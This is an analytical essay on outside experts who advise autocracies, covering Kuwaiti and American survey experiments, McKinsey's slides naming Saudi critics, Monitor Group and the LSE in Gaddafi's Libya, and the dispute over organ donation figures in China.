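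When a reform fails, rulers usually blame the experts who worked on it and hire new ones. PricewaterhouseCoopers replaced McKinsey on Bahrain's schools and made some of the same recommendations. An urban planner in Kuwait said each new team receives terms of reference copied from earlier ones. Officials keep poor records of past attempts, so the next minister and team can begin with the same unrealistic hopes.

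Jones concludes that experts enable this overconfidence but don't cause it, and her evidence wouldn't support a much stronger claim. The UAE's leaders shortened the school plan themselves and might have chosen three years, or two, without any advisers. She had no comparison group of rulers who governed without experts, and she accepts that consultants in democracies may soften bad news too. Her evidence that advisers censor themselves is much stronger, because several admitted to it even though people who sell advice have good reason to present themselves as fearless.

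She expects the problem to be milder in poorer autocracies, which have less money to spend on wishful thinking, and in those where some institution reviews projects properly. She also found that experts do better on narrow technical tasks than as advisers to the ruler. This is somewhat encouraging for researchers who test an interior ministry's chatbot, but their presence could still lead the ministry to release a system that it wouldn't have dared to release on its own. Suppose they find forty dangerous answers and the minister wants to launch next month anyway. If they object once and then stay to help with the launch, officials may take that as a sign that the problems are minor.

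### Three experiments in Kuwait

In the experiments, students at two large universities in Kuwait City read an invented newspaper article about a major reform and answered questions about it. Jones varied the article's description of the experts involved. The table shows average support for the reform on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Students | What Jones varied | Support for the reform | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
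|---|---|---|---|
| 281 women | No experts, or international experts | 67 without experts, 63 with them | 0.29 |
| 200 women | Nationality of the experts | 63 for American, 71 for Kuwaiti, 71 for Chinese | 0.47 (American against either of the others) |
| 167 men | Experts who "arrived yesterday", or who had lived in Kuwait for ten years | 49 for new arrivals, 71 for long-term residents | 1.23 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

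In the first experiment, some women read about a school reform and others about a plan to reduce traffic. One version of each article credited the plan to political leaders alone, and the other added a team of international experts with impressive credentials. Mentioning the experts lowered support for both plans, but the effect was small. A randomly chosen woman who read a version without the experts would be more supportive than one who read a version with them about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the experts had made no difference.

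The women then read that a similar project in the UAE had failed. After this news, support was 72 without experts and 64 with them, a larger gap than before (d = 0.40). Jones measured six outcomes in this experiment, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. Under a strict correction for this, the initial gap in support (p = 0.012) would no longer be statistically significant, but the gap after the news (p = 0.003) would still be.

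Women who read about experts also scored 96 for patriotism, compared with 99 for the others (d = 0.29). Almost everyone was at the top of that scale, so a few less enthusiastic women could account for the difference. But the women who read about experts were more optimistic about technological progress (66 compared with 57). They also expected Kuwait, which has never won a Nobel Prize, to win about ten in the next decade, while the other group expected about six.

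The two groups were equally confident that the reform would succeed, which is a little surprising. If the women had thought the experts incompetent, their confidence should have fallen along with their support. They may have resented the experts for another reason, such as their cost or the implication that Kuwaitis couldn't do the work.

The second experiment suggests that being foreign was not the main problem, because Chinese experts did as well as Kuwaiti ones and only the Americans did worse. Students were also more confident of success with Chinese experts (60) than with Kuwaiti ones (50). Jones suspects that Kuwaitis had watched too many Western teams come and go, whereas Chinese experts had no such history there. This is plausible, but she didn't ask the students about it. She also had no group that read about the plan without experts, so we can't tell whether Kuwaiti and Chinese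 experts raised support or just lowered it less than the Americans did.

The difference between new and long-term experts was by far the largest. Students' confidence in the experts themselves was 47 for the new arrivals and 82 for the residents. However, the phrase "arrived yesterday" comes close to prompting readers to object, and the gap might have been smaller if the article had described experts on a six-month contract.

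This result and the interviews suggest that advisers are most willing to tell a ruler the truth when they have just arrived and the public trusts them least. After ten years they have usually learned to keep quiet, even though they now have the public's trust and know the country well.

All of these results come from students in one country reacting to news that Jones made up. She studied women in the first two experiments and men in the third, so she can't say how Kuwaiti men would respond to American experts, for example. Jones argues that students are a relevant audience because many later work for the government, and she reports meeting similar disillusionment elsewhere in the Gulf.

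The students also may not have answered honestly. Jones and Jocelyn Sage Mitchell found in 2025 that men in five Arab countries gave safer, more pro-government answers to male interviewers, so the near-perfect patriotism scores may be too high. This is less of a problem when comparing the groups, because Jones assigned the articles at random and students in every group had the same reasons for caution.

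If the results hold more widely, experts who fear making an autocracy more popular with its own citizens may have less to worry about than they think. But Jones tested the effect of a team of experts advising on a reform, not that of a safety certificate, which might reassure people in a way that news of another consulting contract does not.

### What Americans think of autocracies that reform

In *Authoritarian Reforms and External Legitimacy* (2026), Jones studied opinion abroad with three experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. In the first, 3,378 people read about an imaginary conservative country in the Middle East with good hotels, no democracy and no free press. Some also read that it was carrying out one of six reforms, in areas such as women's rights, education and climate change. On a scale from 0 to 100, the country scored an average of 34.7 among people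 who read about no reform, and almost ten points more among those who read about one (d = 0.44).

That description gave people little else to judge by, so the second experiment was a harder test. Each of 2,204 Americans judged five imaginary regimes that varied at random in wealth, repressiveness, whether they were American allies, and several other traits. Jones asked how favorably people viewed the regime and trade with it, and whether they supported cutting diplomatic ties or boycotting its products. On seven-point scales, reform raised goodwill by 0.25 points and lowered support for punishment by only 0.11. Reform seems to help an autocracy gain goodwill more than it helps it avoid sanctions.

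Some respondents also read that observers doubted the reform because of the country's history and human rights record, which reduced the extra goodwill but did not eliminate it. Experts who help with a reform might therefore limit how much credit the government gets abroad by criticizing it publicly, although the advisers Jones interviewed in the Gulf would have risked their jobs by doing so.

The third experiment, with 1,317 people in July 2023, compared types of reform. Domestic reforms, such as cleaner elections and stronger civil liberties, raised goodwill by 0.56 points. Work on global issues, such as climate change, poverty and scientific progress, raised it by 0.44. A reform that expanded women's rights and free speech raised it most. The pattern was similar when Jones replaced the imaginary country with Saudi Arabia, about which many Americans already had strong opinions. She didn't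 include AI safety, but an AI safety program presented as a service to the world would probably count as work on a global issue.

On average, Americans hardly cared whether a reform had expert help. In the second experiment, though, the experts' nationality mattered. American experts made respondents more favorable toward the regime and toward trade with it, while experts from other countries made them less favorable toward both.

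### Why approval at home and abroad can diverge

The same American advisers could therefore improve a Gulf government's standing in the United States while making its reform less popular in Kuwait than Kuwaiti or Chinese advisers would. Americans read that a distant monarchy has hired people from a familiar university to help improve its schools, whereas Kuwaitis have probably seen earlier school reforms fail and know who paid for them. "All their eyes are on our money," an Emirati adviser told Jones about foreign consultants.

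Americans may take the presence of American experts as a sign that someone they trust is monitoring the project. Local specialists may see the same experts as competitors who get the job because rulers prefer white Westerners, a complaint Jones heard in Bahrain.

We shouldn't conclude that experts always make a reform more popular abroad and less popular at home. The American experiments mostly compare a reform with no reform, while the first Kuwaiti experiment compares a reform with experts to the same reform without them. None of these studies tested the same announcement on both audiences. Most of the Kuwaiti groups also gave the reforms fairly high scores, so a reform could be popular in both places even if the experts were not.

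Autocrats also have their own reasons to reform. Bush, Donno and colleagues (2025), in *US Retrenchment and Liberal Norms in Illiberal Regimes*, argue that elections, women's rights reforms and limited press freedom can increase a regime's support at home and help it manage its opponents. They expect many of these practices to survive even as the United States loses interest in promoting democracy. If they are right, a government may want foreign experts for domestic reasons that have little to do with its image abroad.

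Researchers deciding whether to let a ministry use their names should consider where it will use them. A press release aimed at Washington could help the government more than one aimed at local newspapers, particularly if the researchers are American.

### McKinsey's list of Saudi critics

McKinsey, an American consulting firm, has worked in Saudi Arabia since 1957. Local businessmen joked about its influence by calling the planning ministry the "McKinsey Ministry". A McKinsey report prompted the kingdom's new economic direction in 2016, according to Brookings' *Saudi Arabia's McKinsey reshuffle*. Low oil prices had forced the government to cut spending.

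In October 2018, less than three weeks after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul, The New York Times reported that a nine-page McKinsey document had named three people who led this criticism. Three days later, US Senator Elizabeth Warren (2018) wrote to McKinsey to ask who had received the document. Her letter noted that Saudi officials had since reportedly arrested one of the three, imprisoned two relatives of the second and shut down the Twitter account of the third.

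The second of them, Omar Abdulaziz, had asylum in Canada and later sued McKinsey. His *Complaint* (Abdulaziz, 2021) attaches what he believes to be the document. Press reports dated the document to 2015, but these slides are from late 2016 and cover tweets from 27 September to 27 October that year. They look like ordinary market research. McKinsey's analyst counted more than 20,000 tweets about austerity, classified 22% as negative and 5% as positive, and found that cuts to university allowances were the most discussed topic. One slide, headed "Major influencers in Saudi driving discussion regarding austerity measures", lists the three names with follower counts and sample tweets.

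A soft drink company might order a similar analysis before changing a recipe, but in a country that imprisons its critics, the police could also use the slide to help decide whom to arrest first.

In its reply, McKinsey denied that any Saudi authority had commissioned a report to identify critics. It said the document was a brief overview of public information and was not prepared for any government entity. Its "intended primary audience was internal", McKinsey said, which does not rule out other readers. The firm said it was "horrified by the possibility, however remote" of misuse, had seen no evidence of it, and was investigating who had received the document.

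It is hard to say how much harm the slides did. Abdulaziz alleged that McKinsey either gave them to the Saudi government or let it get hold of them. The Saudi authorities had already known about him for years and had cancelled his scholarship by 2013. He also says that Saudi agents had recruited Twitter employees, one of whom looked at the data of nearly 6,000 users in 2015. His brothers were arrested in the summer of 2018, more than a year and a half after the slides. But he says that nobody had harassed or arrested his family before McKinsey named him. His lawyer argued that McKinsey should have known the danger of picking out three people from thousands of critics, according to Courthouse News.

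That argument seems right about the analyst's judgment even if the slides changed nothing. The analyst could not have known which names the security services already had. McKinsey could have described what people disliked about austerity without naming anyone, and a client interested only in economic policy would have lost very little.

In *Abdulaziz v. McKinsey* (2022), three Second Circuit judges upheld a lower court's 2021 dismissal of the case without having to settle these questions. They agreed that McKinsey owed Abdulaziz no duty of care under New York law, even if it should have foreseen that the government would target him. Such a duty generally requires control over the person who does the harm, or a special relationship with the victim. The judges observed that Abdulaziz's own complaint suggested the government controlled McKinsey, not the reverse. He had alleged that the Saudi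 government arrested and beat a McKinsey partner during a 2017 crackdown and that the firm then fired the partner, whereas the advisers Jones interviewed mostly worried about losing their jobs.

### McKinsey's later rules

McKinsey and its competitors kept their ties to the Saudi government after Khashoggi's death, as Forsythe, Mazzetti and colleagues (2018) reported in *Consulting Firms Keep Lucrative Saudi Alliance, Shaping Crown Prince's Vision*. In 2019 McKinsey tightened its rules for choosing clients. According to McKinsey's *Client selection*, partners must now assess each project's country, institution, topic, individuals and operational risks, and consider whether it could unintentionally harm vulnerable people. A committee of senior leaders decides the hardest cases.

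The firm also refuses to work for defense, intelligence, justice or police institutions in non-democratic countries, with limited exceptions for aid and humanitarian work. It classifies countries using the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores them from 0 to 10. A senior partner told the Canadian parliament in 2023 that the cutoff for defense agencies was a score of six, according to openparliament.ca.

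This rule sensibly combines a country's rating with the nature of the office that wants help. McKinsey could not test a chatbot for an autocracy's interior ministry, but it could test one for the same country's weather service. A fixed threshold also spares partners from arguing about a profitable client's character each time.

The rule would probably not have prevented the slides about Saudi critics. McKinsey says they were not made for any government client, police or otherwise, and they were about economic policy. The requirement to consider unintended harm might have prevented them, but it applies to client projects, and the firm says this was mainly an internal document. An AI company with a similar rule could make the same mistake if one of its engineers built a tool for a tourism ministry that ranked the country's most influential complainers.

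Outsiders also have trouble checking what the firm does for the clients it still accepts. In November 2023 a US Senate subcommittee subpoenaed McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and two smaller firms for records of their work for Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, a state fund worth about $700 billion. The Saudi government obtained court orders against disclosure, on the grounds that the records were classified. It also insisted that the consultants count as "public employees", according to The Irish Times' *Top US consultancies face scrutiny over role in Saudi Arabia's sports push* (2024).

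At a hearing in February 2024, the heads of McKinsey and BCG told senators that their employees in Saudi Arabia could go to jail if the firms handed over details of their work there without the kingdom's approval (The Irish Times, *McKinsey and BCG warn staff face jail if they reveal Saudi work*, 2024). Bob Sternfels, McKinsey's managing partner, said the firm was "between a rock and a hard place". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led the inquiry, said, "You have chosen the Saudi side, not the American side" (Capital News Service, *Senators question loyalty of US consultants withholding subpoenaed information on Saudi work*, 2024). In April 2025, BCG still described itself as caught between the subpoena and Saudi injunctions, which had by then become permanent (BCG, 2025).

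The danger to employees may well have been real, but the firms had accepted it when they placed staff in Saudi Arabia and agreed to contracts under Saudi law. Gulf state funds now also invest in AI companies, which could face the same conflict. A safety researcher who wants to be able to report a dangerous finding should settle which country's law governs the contract before any colleagues move to the Gulf.

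## A university and a consultancy in Gaddafi's Libya

McKinsey's work in Saudi Arabia was publicly known, though the details were secret. In 2007 several famous scholars published hopeful articles about Libya under Muammar Gaddafi, its ruler since 1969. A consulting firm with a Libyan contract was paying them, which few of their readers could have known. In the same period the London School of Economics (LSE) taught Gaddafi's son Saif and trained Libyan officials, and it later accepted a gift from Saif's foundation.

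All of this had a plausible purpose. In 2003 Libya took responsibility for the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and agreed to pay the victims' families, as KUNC's *U.S. Firm Under Fire For Gadhafi Makeover Contract* (2011) recounts. It also gave up its weapons of mass destruction programs, and the United States opened an embassy in Tripoli. Western governments encouraged further contact, and many people hoped that Saif, who presented himself as a reformer, would change the country.

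Those hopes ended in February 2011, when the regime killed hundreds of protesters and Saif sided with his father. The LSE's director, Howard Davies, resigned on 3 March, and the school commissioned an independent inquiry from Lord Woolf, a former Lord Chief Justice. *An inquiry into the LSE's links with Libya* (Woolf, 2011) drew on interviews with 64 witnesses and nearly ten years of emails.

### Monitor's visitors and their articles

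Monitor Group, a consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, founded by Harvard academics, began working for Libya in May 2006. McCauley, a journalist who covers public relations, reports fees of $3 million and expenses of up to $2.5 million. Monitor was to help with an economic strategy and to "Enhance the Profile of Libya and Muammar Qadhafi", according to Sunlight Foundation's *US Consulting Group Working For Libya Did Not Register As Foreign Agent* (2011).

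In a 2006 memo described by The Harvard Crimson, Monitor promised to bring prominent American thinkers to Libya. It would choose people whose ideas were relevant to the officials they met, and also consider "the strength of their influence in guiding US foreign policy." The second criterion has little to do with what a visitor can teach Libyans about running an economy.

The visitors included the Harvard political scientists Joseph Nye and Robert Putnam, Francis Fukuyama of Stanford, Benjamin Barber of Rutgers, and the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who had directed the LSE until 2003. Giddens went twice, and on the second trip he and Barber joined Gaddafi in a televised discussion.

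In 2007 Barber wrote in the Washington Post that Libya could become the first Arab state to move peacefully to stable, "non-autocratic" government without open Western intervention. Giddens wrote in the Guardian that it could become "the Norway of North Africa", according to The Nation's *Professors Paid by Qaddafi*. Nye's article in The New Republic mixed praise with criticism. He thought Gaddafi's willingness to spend so much time discussing ideas with a professor suggested he was looking for a new strategy. It may have, but Gaddafi also had a good reason to be attentive because his government was paying to improve his image.

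Nye told his readers that Monitor had invited him and that it was helping Libya open itself to the global economy, so they could see that his host had an interest in Libya's image. He didn't tell them that he was a paid consultant to Monitor, which he confirmed to Mother Jones in 2011. He may well have written the same thing for free, but his readers needed to know about the money to decide how far to trust his impressions.

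Some visitors were poorly informed themselves. Putnam has said he didn't know that the program aimed to influence public opinion and would have refused to take part if he had. PJ Media's *U.S. PR Firm Aiding Libya May Have Violated Federal Law* (2011) quotes Barber as saying "I didn't take money from Gaddafi", on the grounds that Monitor's money came from Saif's foundation. But Monitor later named its client as the General People's Committee, which was Libya's cabinet. The foundation was also hardly separate from the state. Woolf found that about 25 million of the foundation's 27 million dinars of income in one annual report came from a body that Colonel Gaddafi had set up.

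Jones's experiments suggest that news of reform makes Americans think somewhat better of an autocracy, but nobody measured how much these articles changed readers' minds. Dirk Vandewalle, a historian of modern Libya, worried more about the effect on Gaddafi, who could conclude from the visits that the world took his ideas about democracy seriously (TheBlaze's *Harvard Professors Hauled in Big Cash Consulting for Gadhafi* (2011)). If Vandewalle was right, the visits may have made reform less likely, because a ruler who thinks famous scholars admire his system has less reason to change it.

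### Registering as a foreign agent

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political or public relations work in the United States for foreign governments to register and report what they earn. Its purpose is to let Americans judge these people's statements "in the light of their associations", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Report of the Attorney General to the Congress of the United States*.

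Monitor did not register when it took the contract. "Monitor is not a lobbying group", it wrote in one memo, although the law covers much more than lobbying. In 2009 a Libyan opposition group put Monitor's confidential papers online, including a proposal for a book of Gaddafi's conversations with expert visitors. The firm apologized for the book project in 2011, after the uprising drew reporters to the story. It then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review its work and admitted that it should have registered some of that work (Talking Points Memo's *Consulting Firm Admits Errors In Work For Libya*).

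Monitor registered on 6 May 2011 and reported receiving $2.25 million. Its managing partner acknowledged "some mistakes along the way" but stood by most of the work in Libya.

The firm had run little legal risk by staying silent. Prosecutors had won no criminal cases under the act since 1966 and had brought only three indictments, according to Mother Jones' *DOJ Shows Sudden Interest in Undisclosed Foreign Lobbying* (2011). When officials wrote to a suspected agent, they typically relied on news articles, so the government was getting information from reporters that reporters should have been able to find in the register.

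### Saif Gaddafi's doctorate

Saif first applied to the LSE in November 2001, and three departments turned him down. The philosophy department admitted him to a master's program in 2002. A year later he applied for a doctorate in the government department, which rejected him again. Some professors proposed a year of special preparation, but Rodney Barker, who handled the department's doctoral admissions, warned that treating one candidate this way could be "immensely damaging to the reputation of the school".

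The philosophers then took Saif as a research student. They gave some weight to the good an applicant might later do, a practice Woolf calls the "idealism factor". Richard Bradley, one of Saif's supervisors, said Saif's marks were good enough for the department to consider him but didn't make a clear case on merit alone. The department also thought his long exposure to liberal ideas might do Libya a great deal of good.

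The department was strict in some respects. It twice refused to promote him to full doctoral status, and in 2007 his examiners made him revise his thesis on how civil society could make global institutions more democratic. He received the degree in October 2008. But his teachers had repeatedly suspected that other people were helping him too much. When the LSE searched his email account in 2011, it found that an assistant had been revising drafts from taped conversations with him. Data in the files suggested that someone had also worked on the thesis on Monitor's computers.

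The philosophers heard a rumor in early 2008 that Saif had hired help, but decided not to investigate because they wouldn't have done so for any other student. Woolf objected that few other students could have afforded so much help, so treating Saif the same way left the school badly protected. He didn't decide whether Saif had cheated, because the University of London was investigating that separately. By November 2011 Saif seemed likely to keep the degree, according to Times Higher Education's *Woolf returns damning verdict on LSE’s Libya links* (2011).

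### The gift from Saif's foundation

About six weeks after the LSE confirmed Saif's doctorate, David Held asked him for a donation. Held co-directed the LSE's Centre for Global Governance and had commented on two chapters of the thesis. The foundation pledged £1.5 million over five years, and the two sides signed the agreement on 17 July 2009, the day of Saif's graduation ceremony. According to The Independent, the LSE received only the first £300,000.

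Held told Woolf that he would not have taken money from Colonel Gaddafi's regime, so it mattered to him that the money would come from private companies. Saif said the companies were BP, Shell and British Gas. Peter Sutherland, who chaired both BP and the LSE's governing council, could have told his colleagues how unlikely this was, but nobody mentioned it to him. Saif's assistant later named three other companies, all doing or seeking business in Libya. One had a record of paying bribes to win contracts. No one at the LSE telephoned any of the companies, and no one had identified a sponsor for the last £600,000.

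Private money may have been worse than state money. Foreign contractors had no obvious reason to support a research center in London except to please a man with influence over Libyan contracts. Mary Kaldor, the center's other director, saw a problem in May 2009 and wrote to Held, "Surely it's meant for poor Libyans!"

Fred Halliday, the LSE's leading expert on the Arab world, made the argument in full that October. He called the companies' payments to the foundation "a form of down payment" on contracts. The council read a shortened version of his memo, but Held and Davies told its members that other experts disagreed. Held was relying mainly on George Joffé of Cambridge, who told Woolf that he wouldn't have accepted the money either. The council confirmed the gift without learning about the bribery or the change of sponsors.

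### Courses for Libyan officials

The LSE's commercial subsidiary also won a £2.2 million contract to train Libyan civil servants. Between 2008 and 2010 it taught 338 people in Libya subjects such as budgeting, regulation and policy evaluation, and 191 of them went on to a management course in London. The LSE ran an open selection process, partly to prevent the regime from sending only loyalists. Many participants were doctors, teachers or engineers, and the course's director knew of none from the police, the military or the intelligence services.

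Knowing how to budget does little to help a government find dissidents, and Woolf saw no reason to criticize the training in itself. Mahmoud Jibril, the official who commissioned it, had told the LSE that the Libyan administration was corrupt and slow, and he became a leader of the rebels' council in 2011. That suggests the LSE had found a real reformer, although he evidently held those views before the courses began.

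The problem was how the LSE got the work. One of Saif's assistants requested it while Saif was still a student, a few months after he had raised with Davies the idea of training. The school had a firm rule against accepting gifts from current students but had never decided whether the rule covered contracts.

### What Woolf concluded

Woolf found no evidence that anyone had knowingly sought personal advantage at the school's expense. He blamed poor management, and thought that nobody at the LSE had known the full extent of its ties to Libya before his inquiry. Davies knew about most of them and had added two himself, by visiting the country as the British prime minister's economic envoy and by joining an advisory board of Libya's sovereign wealth fund. The school judged each new tie separately, and no one considered them together until the council raised the matter in October 2009.

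He made 15 recommendations. The most important was a code of ethics for the whole school, with a committee to deal with problems under it. He also wanted clear guidance on how much help a doctoral student may receive and better procedures for examining donations. The LSE accepted all 15, according to BBC News' *LSE criticised for links with Gaddafi regime in Libya*.

### Whether they could have known

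Barber complained in 2011 that critics were trying to "rewrite history". Odisha TV's *Gaddafi paid millions to US firms to polish his image* quotes Nye as saying he had gone because Gaddafi seemed to be changing his policy and "introducing new ideas could further reform". Woolf partly agreed with this kind of defense. He wrote that if Saif had become the reformer people expected, the LSE might have won praise for its part in the change, and there would probably have been no inquiry.

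They have a point, since a reasonable gamble can still fail. But the defense works much better for some of the ties than for others. A well-informed person could see what was wrong with the gift without foreseeing the 2011 crackdown. Halliday generally favored contact with Libya and had advised Davies to accept the job as envoy, but in 2009 he opposed the gift. He still considered Libya one of the most dictatorial Arab states and Saif a central member of the regime. The LSE's own fundraising office had noted in March 2009 that the foundation depended entirely on Saif's will, but the note never reached the council.

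Official encouragement is a weaker excuse. Sutherland recalled that the council saw no reason for the LSE to resist when Libya was "being brought into the fold". openDemocracy's *Fred Halliday was right* criticizes Woolf for not challenging this reasoning, which treats a university as an instrument of government policy. The criticism is a little unfair, because Woolf says elsewhere that an institution must assess the risks for itself even when the government supports the work. Oxford made its own assessment in 2002, when a senior Foreign Office official asked whether it could admit Saif. A professor replied that Saif wasn't sufficiently qualified, and the Foreign Office accepted the answer.

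If Saif had taken power in 2011 and called free elections, the trained officials would have been even more useful, and Nye's article would have looked perceptive. But Nye's readers would still have lacked a fact they needed in 2007, the LSE would still have risked taking the proceeds of bribery, and Saif's examiners would still not have known how much help he had received.

### Safeguards that did not depend on the outcome

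The simplest safeguard was a one-sentence disclosure in each article that Monitor had paid the author and that Libya was paying Monitor. Readers would have trusted the authors somewhat less, but only as much as the payment warranted. Monitor also should have told its visitors plainly what the program was for. Putnam said he would not have gone if he had known.

Registration in 2006 would have helped less directly, because few people check a government register before reading a magazine. But reporters and editors sometimes check it, and they could have asked the authors about the contract before publishing the articles.

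The LSE could have called the supposed donors and had someone other than Held present the case for a gift to his own center. After the October 2009 meeting, the council asked for a "devil's advocate" whenever it considered a controversial donation. A single list of the school's Libyan ties would have shown Davies how they were adding up. These measures didn't require a correct prediction about Saif, and the school could still have trained civil servants.

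Jones recommends that institutions advising autocracies disclose more about their clients, their work and its results, according to Democracy Digest's *Weaponizing advice?*. Researchers who tested the interior ministry's chatbot could follow this advice by naming the ministry as their client, stating their fee and publishing how many of the forty dangerous answers the ministry had fixed before launch. The ministry might refuse to let them publish that number, so the researchers should ask before signing the contract.

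## Transplant doctors and organ donation reform in China

Transplant doctors made some of their cooperation with China depend on reform, unlike the consultants and professors who helped Libya. Chinese hospitals were taking organs from executed prisoners. The Transplantation Society, the doctors' main international body, refused some kinds of cooperation while the practice lasted, and advised the officials who said they wanted to end it. China promised to stop from 2015, but doctors still disagree about whether it did.

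### Organs from executed prisoners

Official counts show about 120,000 organ transplants in China between 1977 and 2009, but only 130 voluntary donations. Nearly all the other organs came from prisoners, under rules that courts, prosecutors and ministries issued in 1984. Officials denied this for years. When a Chinese surgeon told the US Congress in 2001 that he had helped remove skin from executed prisoners, a foreign ministry spokeswoman called his testimony "sensational lies". Officials first publicly admitted the practice in late 2005, according to *Analysis of official deceased organ donation data* (Robertson, Hinde and Lavee, 2019).

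*The Transplantation Society's Policy on Interactions With China* (Tibell, 2007), written by the chair of the society's ethics committee, explains why the society objected to using organs from executed prisoners even if they had agreed to donate. Nobody can tell whether a person awaiting execution has agreed freely. Doctors should also take no part in executions, just as medicine's rules forbid them to assist torture. Some hospitals advertised to foreign patients, and some guaranteed a second transplant within weeks if the first failed. Tibell worried that the large sums paid for these transplants might lead courts to impose more death sentences.

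A worse allegation emerged in 2006. Two Canadians, the lawyer David Matas and the former politician David Kilgour, reported that surgeons were killing detained followers of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, for their organs. China denied it. The society called the report alarming but could not investigate it, so it asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to seek a United Nations inquiry.

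### What the society refused and what it offered

| Contact with Chinese doctors | The society's 2007 rule |
|---|---|
| Membership | Closed to anyone who obtained or transplanted prisoners' organs |
| Attending meetings | Open |
| Presenting research | Closed to studies of patients who had received prisoners' organs |
| Joint research | Members should stay out of such studies |
| Lectures and advice | Allowed if they moved Chinese programs toward the society's standards |
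| Training | Allowed if trainees learned about alternatives and agreed to follow the standards throughout their careers |
| International registries | Could record patients who had received prisoners' organs, with a clear label, but not use the data for research |

These rules gave ambitious surgeons a reason to want reform, since they cared about conferences and foreign colleagues. Training was the riskiest item because a surgeon who learns to transplant a liver can do so whoever the liver came from, and the society had no way to enforce a promise about the rest of the surgeon's career.

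The society also worked with China's vice minister of health, Huang Jiefu, who became the architect of the reforms. The China Medical Board, an American foundation, has given nearly $2 million since 2006, partly to build a national computer system for allocating organs. When the system was ready, Francis Delmonico, a former chair of the society's ethics committee, wrote that the Chinese people had to be able to trust a system that distributed organs fairly (AST's *A Welcomed New National Policy in China* (2013)).

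The policy was much clearer about what members should refuse than about what evidence would show that China had changed.

### The promise to stop

In March 2012 Huang announced that China would stop using prisoners' organs within three to five years, as Romano and Piazza (2012) reported in *The Use of Organs from Executed Prisoners in China*. At a conference in Hangzhou on 2 November 2013, the leaders of 38 large transplant centers pledged in writing to stop, but hospitals continued the practice. In March 2014, leaders of the society and a related group told President Xi Jinping in an open letter that the world "scorned" China for it. On 3 December 2014 Huang promised that, from 1 January 2015, all organs would come from voluntary donors.

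Within weeks he seemed to qualify the promise. He told the People's Daily that death-row prisoners "are also citizens" and that the state should encourage them if they wished to atone by donating. In another interview, he suggested that their organs could go through the new computer system. After criticism abroad, he told The New York Times that he had been speaking only "philosophically". If hospitals could register prisoners as citizen donors, a rise in citizen donors would no longer show that hospitals had stopped using prisoners' organs.

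The society held its congress in Hong Kong in August 2016, and Huang spoke there. BioEdge's *Transplant doctors clash over Chinese organ donor system* describes it as the end of a long embargo on Chinese research. In February 2017 Huang presented his donation figures at the Vatican, although some people there had opposed inviting him (PBS, *One doctor's war against global organ trafficking*, 2017). That July, according to Chinese media, the society, the WHO and two other bodies wrote to Huang that China's system was "ethically proper".

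### Donation figures that fit a formula

Matthew Robertson, a researcher on Chinese politics, worked with Raymond Hinde and Jacob Lavee, an Israeli heart transplant surgeon, to test the figures that Huang and his colleagues had presented. They found that a very simple formula, 108 times the square of the number of years since 2010, came close to reproducing the number of deceased donors. The table extends their formula to 2018 and 2024, years they did not use to calculate it.

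| Year | Donors China reported | Donors by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 132 | 108 |
| 2012 | 433 | 432 |
| 2013 | 849 | 972 |
| 2014 | 1,702 | 1,728 |
| 2015 | 2,766 | 2,700 |
| 2016 | 4,080 | 3,888 |
| 2017 | 5,146 | 5,292 |
| 2018 | 6,316 | 6,912 |
| 2024 | 6,744 | 21,168 |

A more flexible curve with three adjustable numbers fits the data to 2016 even better. Its R-squared, the share of the variation in the data that it accounts for, was 0.9993 for donors, 0.9995 for kidney transplants and 0.9989 for liver transplants, where 1 is a perfect fit. The highest R-squared among 50 other countries was about 0.987. Real donations depend on accidents, strokes, grieving families and the staff of 173 hospitals, so Robertson and colleagues concluded that someone had made up the totals to reach a target.

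The fit is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than they believe. Anything that grows fast from almost nothing tends to have a high R-squared, because the growth is much larger than the random variation. A country with a steady number of donors would have a much lower R-squared even if its records were just as tidy. They also compared the size of the errors, and China stood out there too, which partly answers this objection. But R-squared fell to about 0.997 when they added the 2017 figure, and by 2024 the formula no longer fit the data, so officials either stopped following it or never used one.

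The Red Cross Society of China, whose staff are meant to witness every donation, published a second set of figures as running totals on its website, which the researchers saved from 2014 to 2017. Between 10 and 20 March 2016, the totals rose by 30 donors and 640 organs, or about 21 organs per donor, which is impossible. The jump raised the overall average from 2.67 organs per donor back to 2.75. On two other occasions, strange entries brought the average back down to about 2.75 after it had drifted upward.

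Clerks catching up on a backlog could also cause such a jump. Robertson and colleagues reject this explanation because hospitals had to allocate every organ through the national computer system. But that rule doesn't guarantee that the Red Cross kept its website up to date.

Even if officials invented the totals, we would still not know where the organs came from. Hospitals must have had another source if the reported transplants took place with fewer volunteers than officials claimed, but if many of the transplants never took place, officials were only exaggerating. Robertson and colleagues also found signs of real progress, including a Wuhan hospital whose donors rose from 98 in 2013 to 176 in 2015 after it hired a full-time coordinator. They believe that China had a mixed system, in which some hospitals recorded prisoners as volunteers, but they could not estimate how many.

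### What surgeons wrote in their own papers

In *Compliance with ethical standards in the reporting of donor sources* (2019), Rogers, Robertson and colleagues checked whether foreign journals had applied their own rules. They collected 445 English-language studies that followed patients who had received hearts, livers or lungs in mainland China. The studies were published between January 2000 and April 2017 and covered 85,477 transplants.

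Of the studies, 412 (92.5%) didn't report whether any organs came from executed prisoners, and 439 (99%) didn't report that the donors had consented. Yet 324 (73%) reported approval from an ethics board, so the boards or the editors evidently hadn't required this information about donors. Some studies reported that no prisoners' organs were used, but 19 of those included 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor program.

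A study's failure to report the source of an organ doesn't prove that it came from a prisoner, though for the earlier transplants it is hard to think of another source. When the journal PLOS ONE asked about a study of liver patients from 2004 to 2008, the authors confirmed that most organs at their center then had come from executed prisoners (*Retraction* (2019)). Most of this evidence concerns the period before the 2015 promise, and it is more damaging to the journals, which had published the studies without asking where the organs came from.

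Robertson and Lavee (2022), in *Execution by organ procurement*, examined how the donors died. Surgeons usually remove a heart while it is still beating, so they must first establish that the donor's brain is dead. The diagnosis includes a test of whether the patient can breathe unaided, which doctors can perform properly only if the patient already has a breathing tube and is on a ventilator. If the surgical team inserted the tube after declaring brain death, or as the first step of removing the organs, nobody could have done the test properly.

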